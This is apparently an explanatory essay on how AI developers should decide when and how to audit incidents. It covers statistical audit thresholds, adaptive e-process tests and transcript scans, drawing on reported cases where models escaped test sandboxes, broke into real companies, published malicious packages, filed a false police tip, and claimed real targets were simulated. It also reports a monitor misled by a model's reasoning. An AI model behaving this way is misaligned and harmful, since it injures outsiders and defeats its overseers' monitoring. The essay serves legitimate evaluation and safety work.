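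AI developers already have enough incidents that auditing each one separately would be expensive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* relays an Axios report that the two companies are reviewing that many cases from tests and real use. A company may run a model hundreds of thousands of times, so even a low incident rate can produce many incidents. In one evaluation where it could not complete the task any other way, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 escape attempts. If each audit cost a hypothetical $200,000, auditing every attempt separately would cost $300 million and mostly produce the same findings.

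The hospital study suggests a better approach than raising the threshold for severity. Drew and colleagues recommend that a monitor sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, only when the condition starts or stops. An evaluator could likewise open one investigation for each new kind of severe failure and add later examples to it. A sudden rise in the failure rate would deserve a new look, as would an example that did not fit the known cause. Someone would still have to read enough of the later transcripts to be sure they belonged in the same investigation.

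### Starting with a small check

Part of the disagreement between these two positions comes from treating an investigation as all or nothing. Reading one transcript might take an hour, while a full audit might take weeks. A company can read the transcript of every severe event even if it has time to fully audit only a few.

In the running example, a cheap next step would be to read the 99 transcripts that passed to see whether the agent checked each customer's identity. Suppose this review costs 5,000 dollars and raises a concern 80% of the time if there is a systemic defect and 10% of the time if there is not. These numbers are invented too.

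After ten clean reruns, P, the probability of a real defect, is 4.7%. If reading the transcripts turns up a concern, P rises to about 28%, and the company should start the full audit. Otherwise P falls to about 1.1%, and the company can stop. The full audit goes ahead about 13% of the time. Reading the transcripts first has an expected net benefit of about $156,000, compared with $35,000 for auditing straight away, even though it misses a fifth of real defects.

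The same check would not help the company decide whether to audit right after the failure, when P is 61%. Even if the transcripts looked fine, P would still be 26%, far above the threshold. The company should audit either way, so waiting for the check would only delay the audit. The company could still read the transcripts as part of the audit.

A small check must also be able to detect the problem, so rerunning the same test case can't replace reading the other transcripts.

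The drug-testing procedure in the FDA's guidance starts with a search for a laboratory error, which may involve only re-examining the glassware, solutions and calculations. If the evidence of an error is unclear, the firm must go on to a full investigation under a procedure it wrote in advance. This default is important because a company that stopped whenever its first check was inconclusive would save money mainly by missing defects.

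Temporary restrictions can also reduce the harm from each day an investigation continues, which gives the auditors more time. The company could turn off the agent's access to order histories, or pass conversations about them to human staff, though either step has drawbacks. When OpenAI found serious problems with an internal model, it took the model offline while it built new safeguards, a decision that the commentator thezvi praised. Hand was similarly moderate about the barge. He required the attendant to be aboard during working hours unless he had a good excuse, but not to live there like a prisoner.

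### Who should decide

The developer pays for an audit and for any delay, while customers and strangers may bear most of the loss from a missed defect. If the company in the example would pay only $1 million of the $10 million in harm, and counted only that amount, its threshold would be 40% instead of 4%. It would stop investigating after ten clean reruns, even though the audit would be worth its cost to everyone combined.

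Delay can also harm outsiders, for instance if the new version of the agent would fix other faults. That is a reason to include this harm in C, but it does not make the developer's lost sales equivalent to someone else's injury. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article on negligence law, objects to simply adding up the burdens and losses of different people. It proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the heaviest burden and the person who faces the greatest expected loss. A two-week delay might cost each of the company's investors a little, while a disclosed address could put one customer in physical danger. On this comparison, the audit may be warranted even when the totals are close.

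The developer usually has the best information, since it holds the transcripts and knows how the system works. Outsiders may not learn that there is anything to investigate. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI made the acknowledgement a day after independent researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. It then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

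Under the FDA's guidance, a drug manufacturer's production staff contribute to an investigation, but a separate quality unit interprets the results and approves or rejects the batch. If the evidence is inconclusive, the unit should err on the side of caution. The unit still works for the manufacturer, so its independence depends partly on FDA inspectors being able to examine its records.

An AI developer could divide the work in a similar way. The engineers who know the agent would estimate P and D. A team with no responsibility for the release date would estimate L, including losses to outsiders, and decide whether to audit. The company would need to set the threshold before seeing any results, as some developers do when they publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For failures that could seriously hurt people outside the company, an external evaluator with access to the transcripts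 would be a better judge than any internal team, provided its income did not depend on the release. Someone else would have to pay the evaluator, or the developer would at least have to pay it on terms that could not be changed after a bad result.

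## Choosing further tests and deciding when to stop

Once the company decides to audit, it has to choose what to test next. Each kind of test measures something different, so a company that confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion from good results.

### Working outward from the failure

The first tests should be small variations on the case that failed. Suppose that in that case the customer gave only a name, asked about a recent order, and had the same name as another customer. The tester changes one of these features at a time and runs each altered case many times. If the original fails in 30% of runs and a version with a unique name passes 20 times in a row, the shared name almost certainly matters, because 20 straight passes would happen only 0.08% of the time (0.7^20) if the failure rate were still 30%. If the original fails in only 5% of runs, 20 straight passes would happen 36%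 of the time even if the name made no difference, so the tester needs many more runs.

Removing features from the failing case is better than adding them to a passing one. If the agent fails only when two customers share both a name and a postcode, removing either feature stops the failures, and the tester learns that both matter. Adding just one of them to a passing case would not make it fail.

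The effect of a change can also depend on when the agent encounters it. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic later replayed the run with and without edits. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model started the attack in 83% of unedited replays, but in 13% when researchers added a warning to its notes that its actions could hurt real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. A tester who had tried only the later edit would have concluded that the model hardly responds to such information.

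These edits help to find the trigger. To learn how far the problem extends, the company needs other samples.

| Sample | Question it answers | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The failing case with one feature changed | What triggers the failure? | The same request from a customer with a unique name |
| New cases of the same kind | How often does the agent fail on this kind of input? | Other pairs of customers who share a name |
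| A random sample from ordinary use | How often does the agent fail overall? | Recent customer conversations, replayed |
| Other versions of the agent | When did the defect appear, and has an update removed it? | Last month's release |
| Other developers' models | Do other models share the flaw, or does it come from the tools, instructions or test? | Rival models with the same tools and instructions |

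New tests for the same failure should share the suspected trigger but differ in everything else, because near-copies of the failing conversation would mostly repeat one test.

### Why targeted tests cannot give an average rate

Suppose the agent fails on 6 of 20 new same-name cases and on none of 300 conversations picked at random. Pooling the results gives 6 failures in 320, or 1.9%. If the company had run 200 same-name cases and seen 60 failures, the pooled rate would have been 12% for the same agent. The pooled rate depends on how the company divided its tests, so it isn't meaningful.

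Weighting the results by how common each kind of conversation is, as in the earlier estimate, removes this problem. But if only one conversation in 1,000 involves customers with the same name, that group adds 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate, while the 300 clean conversations are still consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. The company therefore learns almost nothing about the overall rate from the targeted cases, although it learns a lot about that group.

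Choosing when to stop can distort the measured failure rate even within one group. If the agent fails on 10% of same-name customers, and the tester stops at the first failure and reports one failure divided by the number of tests, the reported rate would average about 26% over many such audits. To estimate the rate, the tester has to fix the number of cases in advance or use a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

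### Flaws that other models share

Comparing versions can narrow down a cause. If last month's release handles same-name customers correctly, engineers can look at what has changed since. Replaying a failing transcript with other models is a quick way to compare, but it tends to make the original model look worse than it is. When Anthropic tried this with nine models and three of its incident transcripts, the model that had produced the transcript ranked at or near the bottom each time. Mythos 5 declined to continue in about 23% of restarts from its own transcript, while most of the others declined in more than half. Some of that gap is probably real, but the transcripts were available only because those models had failed at those points.

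The GitHub case shows how such a comparison can also understate a shared problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A developer who looked only at those replays might have decided that the problem was confined to Mythos 5, but AISI found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulated tests.

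Testing several models in several environments makes it easier to tell whether the model or the environment caused an anomaly. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. If one model misbehaves on both networks in a test like this, the model is the likelier cause, but if every model misbehaves on one network, that network needs a closer look.

Models from different developers may still share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

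| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and the other features they recorded. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An auditor therefore can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

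Part of this agreement may come from bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Answering a quiz is very different from handling a customer's account, so the finding may not apply to the agent. Still, when a rival's model makes the same mistake as the agent, the company shouldn't conclude too quickly that the test is faulty.

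Shared errors also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An auditor who uses a model as the grader should have people check some of the answers it passes.

If the flaw turns out to be shared, the other developers need to know. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, argues that flaws should be reported in a standard format, with enough detail to reproduce them, to every company that could help fix them. At the time of his talk, people who found flaws usually emailed one company, posted on social media or told nobody.

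Similar failures can have different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping together recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. In his view, the common factor was a lack of monitoring. Fixing one company's network settings would not have prevented the other incidents, though all four organizations could have monitored their tests better.

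### A test that allows the auditor to improvise

An auditor who follows up each result does not know in advance which cases to run or how many, and ordinary significance tests do not allow for this. If the auditor recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant, even a sound agent will eventually fail the audit.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that remains valid no matter how the auditor chooses the next group of cases or when they stop.

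- **The model's claim** is that it performs well enough on every sizeable subgroup of inputs. The auditor decides what counts as sizeable, a share ε of all inputs, and what counts as well enough, an average score q. The claim is then that V(S) ≥ q for every subgroup S with a share of at least ε, where V(S) is the average score on that subgroup.
- **The auditor's claim** is that the search will find a failing subgroup within a budget of m cases, and from then on will keep choosing cases from failing subgroups.

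The auditor tests the model's claim with an e-process, a running score of the evidence against it. The score starts at 1, and if the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim, since no betting strategy makes money on average if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score for a true claim ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so for a 5% error rate the auditor can stop and reject the claim when the score reaches 20.

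### Working out the score by hand

Suppose the claim is that the agent passes at least 90% of the time in every sizeable subgroup, and the auditor bets that it passes only 70% of the time in some subgroup. After each case, the auditor multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 70% pass rate, divided by its probability at a 90% pass rate. A failure multiplies the score by 3 (0.3/0.1), and a pass by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9).

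| Case | Result | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 |
| 1 | Fail | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Fail | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.78 | 7 |
| 4 | Fail | 3 | 21 |

The score is now above 20, so the auditor can reject the claim after only four cases. If the agent really passes 70% of the time in the chosen subgroup, reaching that threshold takes between 20 and 27 cases on average. If it passes exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78), so further testing doesn't raise the score on average.

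The failure that prompted the audit does not count toward the score, because if that case had passed, there would have been no audit and no score. Counting it would start every audit at 3, even when the agent was sound, so only two more failures would take the score to 27. This could raise the error rate from 5% to as much as 15% (3/20).

Reruns of the failing case don't count either. The claim concerns subgroups, so the auditor has to choose a subgroup and draw a case from it at random. Four failed reruns of one known bad case would give a score of 81 but only confirm that the agent fails on that case.

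A 90% pass rate is far too low a standard for disclosing addresses. To test a claim of 99.9% against an alternative of 99%, the auditor would multiply by 10 for each failure and by 0.991 for each pass. Two failures within the first 179 cases would be enough. The definition of "sizeable" needs care too. If same-name customers account for one conversation in 1,000 and ε is 5%, an agent could fail every one of those customers without violating the 90% claim, because even the smallest sizeable subgroup that included all of them would be 98% other conversations.

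The simple score also works poorly when an audit starts slowly. If the auditor spends the first 20 cases on a subgroup where the agent always passes, the score falls to 0.0066. Once the auditor moves to the real problem, reaching 20 would take eight failures in a row, compared with three at the start. Zhou and colleagues therefore test versions that spread the original stake over many possible starting points. Other versions estimate the failure rate as the audit goes on, so the auditor does not have to guess 70% in advance.

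### What a passed audit certifies

A low score may mean that the agent is sound or that the auditor has looked in the wrong places, so it is not enough to pass the agent. To do that, the auditor has to reject their own claim, using a second score that rises each time the agent succeeds.

The second score can start only when the auditor has used up the search budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that a test that starts earlier cannot pass a sound system more often than it wrongly passes a faulty one, because the auditor might find the problem on the next case. Suppose the budget is 40 cases and the auditor tests a 90% pass rate against 98%. Each passed case multiplies the second score by 1.09, and each failed case multiplies it by 0.2. The score would reach 20 after 36 passed cases in a row, counting from the 40th case, so the system needs at least 75 cases to pass the audit. If neither score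 reaches its threshold before the company runs out of time, the audit is inconclusive.

A pass shows that the search did not settle on a failing subgroup. It supports the claim that no failing subgroup exists only if the search would end up choosing cases from failing subgroups whenever there were any. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large budget. For example, an auditor who never thinks to test two customers with the same name can easily pass an agent that confuses them.

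Inventing test cases also limits what an audit can show. A language model asked to write customer conversations may produce too many of one kind and none of another. Zhou and colleagues advise auditors to describe results from such tests as applying to the invented cases, which may only roughly resemble real use. The same advice would apply to cases a person invents.

### How well adaptive audits worked

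Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on faults they had created, so they knew where the faults were. They took 448 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics and assigned each category a probability of a correct answer. With the largest fault, accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. The threshold q was 85%, and they repeated each audit 100 times.

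An auditor who knew exactly where the fault was could reject the claim about the model after about 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the next failure would be, needed more cases. It still did much better than an auditor that spread its tests evenly across known categories and often passed the faulty systems. The adaptive auditor took considerably longer to pass a sound system, because it was better at finding the questions the system was most likely to fail.

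The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use, safety and other circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time when identifying high-priority patients. With q set at 83%, the overall average would have looked acceptable even though 11 of the 28 categories fell below the threshold. The adaptive auditor started without the accuracy of any category, but it learned to draw most often from the weakest ones.

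Even the worst category was too small to count as a failing subgroup on its own, because each category made up 3.6% of the comparisons and ε was 5%. A company that cared about that category in particular would have needed a smaller ε and probably a longer audit.

These results are good evidence that targeted testing can find a concentrated fault using few test cases. They are weaker evidence about faults as rare as the address disclosure, since all the faults in these experiments were fairly common within their subgroups. The auditors were also automated, so it is unclear how well the method would work for human auditors.

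### Finding more examples of a rare failure

To find the cause of the failure, the company may want to compare dozens of examples. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, 5,000 runs will produce about 50 examples. If it fails once in 100,000 runs, getting that many would take five million runs.

Testers can speed up further testing by making the model misbehave more often. They can write a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, change the model's internal activity (known as steering), or fine-tune the model (train it further) on real examples of the behaviour. But the altered model may fail in ways the original never would, which could lead engineers to fix the wrong problem.

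In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this risk is. They gave 20 real user prompts to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and collected 50 million answers to each. They then used simple text searches to find seven behaviours, such as swearing or using Chinese characters, and built 21 tasks in which the behaviour appears in between one in 100,000 and one in ten answers. A method had to make the behaviour appear in at least 10% of answers. Because the researchers had hundreds of genuine examples for each task, they could check whether each method's examples were realistic and covered the full range of genuine ones.

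No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the original model. Prompting and steering stopped improving much after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples continued to improve and matched them after about a million runs. But a million runs would produce only about ten genuine examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour, so the tester still has to do most of the compute-heavy searching. Five training methods from earlier research, all more elaborate, were almost never better than ordinary fine-tuning.

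One task asked what "get sandbagged" means and looked for answers containing a swear word. In the genuine examples, the model swore while trying to explain the phrase. A sample answer from a prompted version opened by insulting the user, and one from a steered version was mostly broken words. On the researchers' measure of realism, where zero is a perfect match, fine-tuning scored 4.3, prompting 25.2 and steering 47.3. An engineer who studied only the steered answers would learn very little about why the original model swears.

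Xun and colleagues found that examples improved when the altered model and the original jointly generated the first words of each answer and the original generated the rest. Even then, prompting and steering remained far from realistic on two models with about 30 billion parameters. All the methods also did worse on two behaviours that text searches can't detect. One was encouraging a user to commit suicide. When explicitly instructed to do this, the small model did so in fewer than 10% of its answers in every run.

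The main tasks used short answers to a single message, and an agent's long series of tool calls would probably be harder to imitate. The company in the example may still get ideas about the cause from altered models, but it should check any idea on the original agent before acting on it. It should not use the number of examples it generated to estimate the failure rate.

### Rebuilding a failure in simulation

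Some failures are too dangerous to repeat, so testers rebuild the situation in a simulation. After its models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic simulated similar situations and tested newer models in them. Another AI system, acting as an automated auditor, built the simulated environments and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
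|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking puzzle whose only solution is out of bounds | At least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| A coding task that the agent cannot finish inside its test environment | An attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| A simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | An attack on the simulated site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hacking results come from 150 runs. Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these tests, but its chart of escape attempts shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70%.

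The zeros in the last row would mean little if the simulation could not provoke an attack from any model. Anthropic checked this with a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its scoring. That variant attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs.

Anthropic has made the three scenarios a standard part of its testing before release. It has since released Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new system card has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public software registries, as Mythos 5 did in one of the real incidents.

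The percentages are hard to interpret because the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often users create the conditions the auditor simulated, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 causes serious harm in ordinary use.

The models' statements raise another doubt. In every hacking run where a model did severe harm, it had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its severe-harm runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated.

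If a model does harm only when it correctly recognises a simulation, it might behave well with real targets, and the test would mainly measure how convincing the simulation was. Anthropic thinks this could explain some of the newer models' results. A language model wrote the simulated people's messages, and they may have sounded that way.

This is hard to accept as a general explanation because Mythos 5 also called real targets simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI test with real internet access. Infobae reports that the model described the people running the GitHub project as part of the simulation while describing other users in the same conversation as real. Kumari reports that when AISI repeatedly told the model that its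 targets were real people unconnected to the test, it often acknowledged the harm and attacked anyway.

An evaluator can reduce the doubt by measuring how often a model decides that it is in a simulation separately from how often it then does harm. The first rate depends heavily on how convincing the simulation is, while the second is more likely to reflect the model itself. Anthropic found that both rates were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, so those two models are unlikely to have improved only because they found the simulation more believable. It remains uncertain how either would treat a real target that it had mistaken for a fake one.

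## Searching old test records after one incident

Old test records show what a model has already done, while a simulation shows what it might do in a situation that testers have built. Anthropic searched its records three times between July and September 2026. Over that time, the number of break-ins it knew about rose from zero to four, and it changed its view of what caused them.

### A trigger from another company

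On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. The models had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), this disclosure led Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

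Anthropic had no failed test of its own to explain. But OpenAI's disclosure gave every developer with similar tests a reason to raise P, the probability of a systemic defect, because developers' models and test environments have a lot in common.

The search began on 23 July. Staff soon found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI lab that month to disclose real-world hacking by its own models.

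The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed any of them. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity, so waiting for a complaint would not have worked. Routine checks had not caught the incidents either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If the sample had covered 10% of runs, the chance of it including at least one of the six would have been about 47% (1 − 0.9^6), and a reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

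### What the models had done

All the incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve secret text. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access open. Anthropic also set no limits in the instructions on where Claude could look for the text.

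| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and reached several hundred rows of production data | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it within about an hour | 1 |
| Internal research model | Broke into a real company's system while looking for a target that had shut down, then stopped | 1 |
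| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | 1 |

The last incident was the oldest, from January, and the July search missed it.

### The records that the first search left out

In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described them more carefully, as runs in which the company had *believed* this was possible. The incidents happened only because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so using the same beliefs to choose which records to search can repeat the mistake.

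Anthropic was also in a hurry to disclose what it had found. It used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of working through every file. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR to review, and a scan of that set revealed the January incident.

If a scanner misclassifies a transcript, engineers can improve the scanner and run it again, but that won't help with transcripts they left out of the search.

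The fourth incident happened in the same partner's environment as the other three, but in a different exercise, and the model got out by the same path as the internal research model had. A search that started from this shared cause and listed every run in the partner's environments since the first one should have included it. An evaluator can compile such a list from records other than the transcripts, such as invoices or logs of calls to the model, and then check that every entry has a transcript. Gathering records for an outsider probably helped because it also made staff take stock of what they had.

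The company in the running example would face the same choice. If it searched only the conversations labelled as account enquiries, it would miss an address that the agent disclosed while discussing a late parcel.

### The two-stage scan

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and those from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included records from reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and logs of subagents (agents that take on work delegated by another agent).

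The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage saves money. If it cost one cent for a model to read a transcript (an invented figure, and surely too low for runs that lasted 34 hours), reading all 481 million would cost $4.8 million, while reading 9.2 million would cost $92,000. The filter can be crude, but it should flag too much rather than too little, because the second stage examines only what the first stage flags. Both stages can miss incidents, so if the first catches 95% of them and the second identifies 80% of those, the scan finds 76% overall.

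A first stage like this one can miss an incident if the telltale address is missing from the transcript, perhaps because a tool truncated its output. It also discards any harmful act that did not involve the internet, such as damage to the developer's own systems. Anthropic's clean result is therefore evidence about one type of incident, but provides little evidence about other misbehaviour in the same 481 million transcripts.

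The second stage requires judgment, since most transcripts that contain a web address show nothing wrong. The model under review can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic found this when it tested a separate tool, its routine offline monitor, on the three incidents from July. The monitor, which also uses a Claude model to read transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and outputs, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

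Hiding the reasoning does not work in every case, though. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. The outputs alone gave little sign that anyone had been hurt. An evaluator could have the second stage read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and keep anything flagged in either reading.

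The September scan found the Mythos 5 incident again, so the reasoning in that incident did not mislead the scan's reviewer. The reviewer could still have missed a less dramatic incident with similar reasoning.

False alarms also limit the second stage. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,500 hours of reading to find seven runs. Tired or sceptical readers may then dismiss real problems. Anthropic reports that human reviewers of its training environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives and left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have.

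### Refinding known incidents

The scan found all four known incidents again. This was a useful check, because a miss would have shown Anthropic that the scan was broken, but it is weak evidence that the scan would find an unknown incident.

One reason is that four incidents are a small sample. If they are independent, a scan that catches each incident with probability s will find all four again with probability s^4, so even a scan that catches only half of all incidents would do this about 6% of the time. By the same 95% rule used for clean reruns, four successes out of four exclude only values of s below about 47%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise that limit to 65%, but four of the seven were near-repeats that attacked the same company, so they are hardly separate tests.

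The more serious problem is that the four known incidents were not a random sample. Earlier searches had already found them, so they were probably among the easier ones to find. They all came from one partner's environments and involved the same fault. By September, Anthropic also knew what they looked like, and a scan designed with them in mind could find all four every time and still miss a different kind of incident.

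Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage discarded, but this works only for common failures and can't rule out a handful of break-ins. If they read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million discarded transcripts and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts.

Planting test cases is more practical. One team could write transcripts of incidents that differ from the known ones, for instance in another partner's environment or with reasoning that explains the harm away, and mix them into the records. A second team that has not seen them would then run the scan. If the scan found all of 59 varied cases, the evaluator could rule out a miss rate above 5% for incidents like the planted ones. A second search by a different method would also help. When METR compared two ways of looking for cheating,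 each found cases the other had missed.

### Incidents below the threshold

Anthropic's statement that it had found nothing else "of similar or worse severity" did not rule out lesser incidents, and some later came to light. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers a later company report on its models' behaviour on US federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic found these events in the review of evaluation transcripts it had begun in July.

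In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, was told to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip through the form. The Philadelphia police had flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. In two other cases, Mythos 5 got data from government servers in ways their operators had not intended. One task was to find where a photo was taken, and the other was to compile statistics that visitors normally pay for.

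These cases are much less severe than breaking into a company, but they extend the problem to a different model and to tasks unrelated to hacking. An evaluator who stopped at the words "no other cases of similar severity" would have missed this. In the running example, the company's search for disclosed addresses might find none even though the agent had been giving out other customers' order numbers for months. Lesser cases are worth recording even if only the severe ones lead to an audit, because they can show how far the cause extends.

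By the end of August, Anthropic had also scanned recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox, the barrier that isolates a test from other systems. It did find that models had made use of faulty sandbox settings, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' environment did not match its description, and in their written reasoning they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

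By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was motivated reasoning, which Anthropic renamed biased reasoning in September and defined as interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Meanwhile, resampling had shown that the research model's decision to stop was unusual.

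Some of the new evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way, had described 72% as part of a simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

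This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, while the original model was busy with a task and had no reason to comment each time. The original had also read in its instructions that it had no internet access, so even an unbiased reader with the same instructions would have been slower to conclude that a system was real.

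Other results are harder to explain away. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero, although the evidence for it had, if anything, become stronger. The model also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity pointed the same way, but the company considers them inconclusive because the tools can produce false explanations.

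The diagnosis affects which records are worth searching. If the cause is an open network connection, the relevant records are from runs that reached the internet. If the model tends to argue its way around limits, it may do so anywhere, including in training, so Anthropic searched there too. Its classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for five models. In the largest group of flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. In about 0.025% of all Mythos 5 episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour because it believed it was in a simulation. That belief was correct, and faults in the environment had left some of the tasks without an available solution.

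Anthropic did not find a single root cause in this evidence. The flagged share did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward the behaviour. In 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Several older models scored between 4.5 and 6, so the score does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved worst in the incidents. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises about respecting boundaries averaged 2.8. Anthropic now believes that leaving such exercises out of the final training was a mistake, but it describes the omission as a contributing factor.

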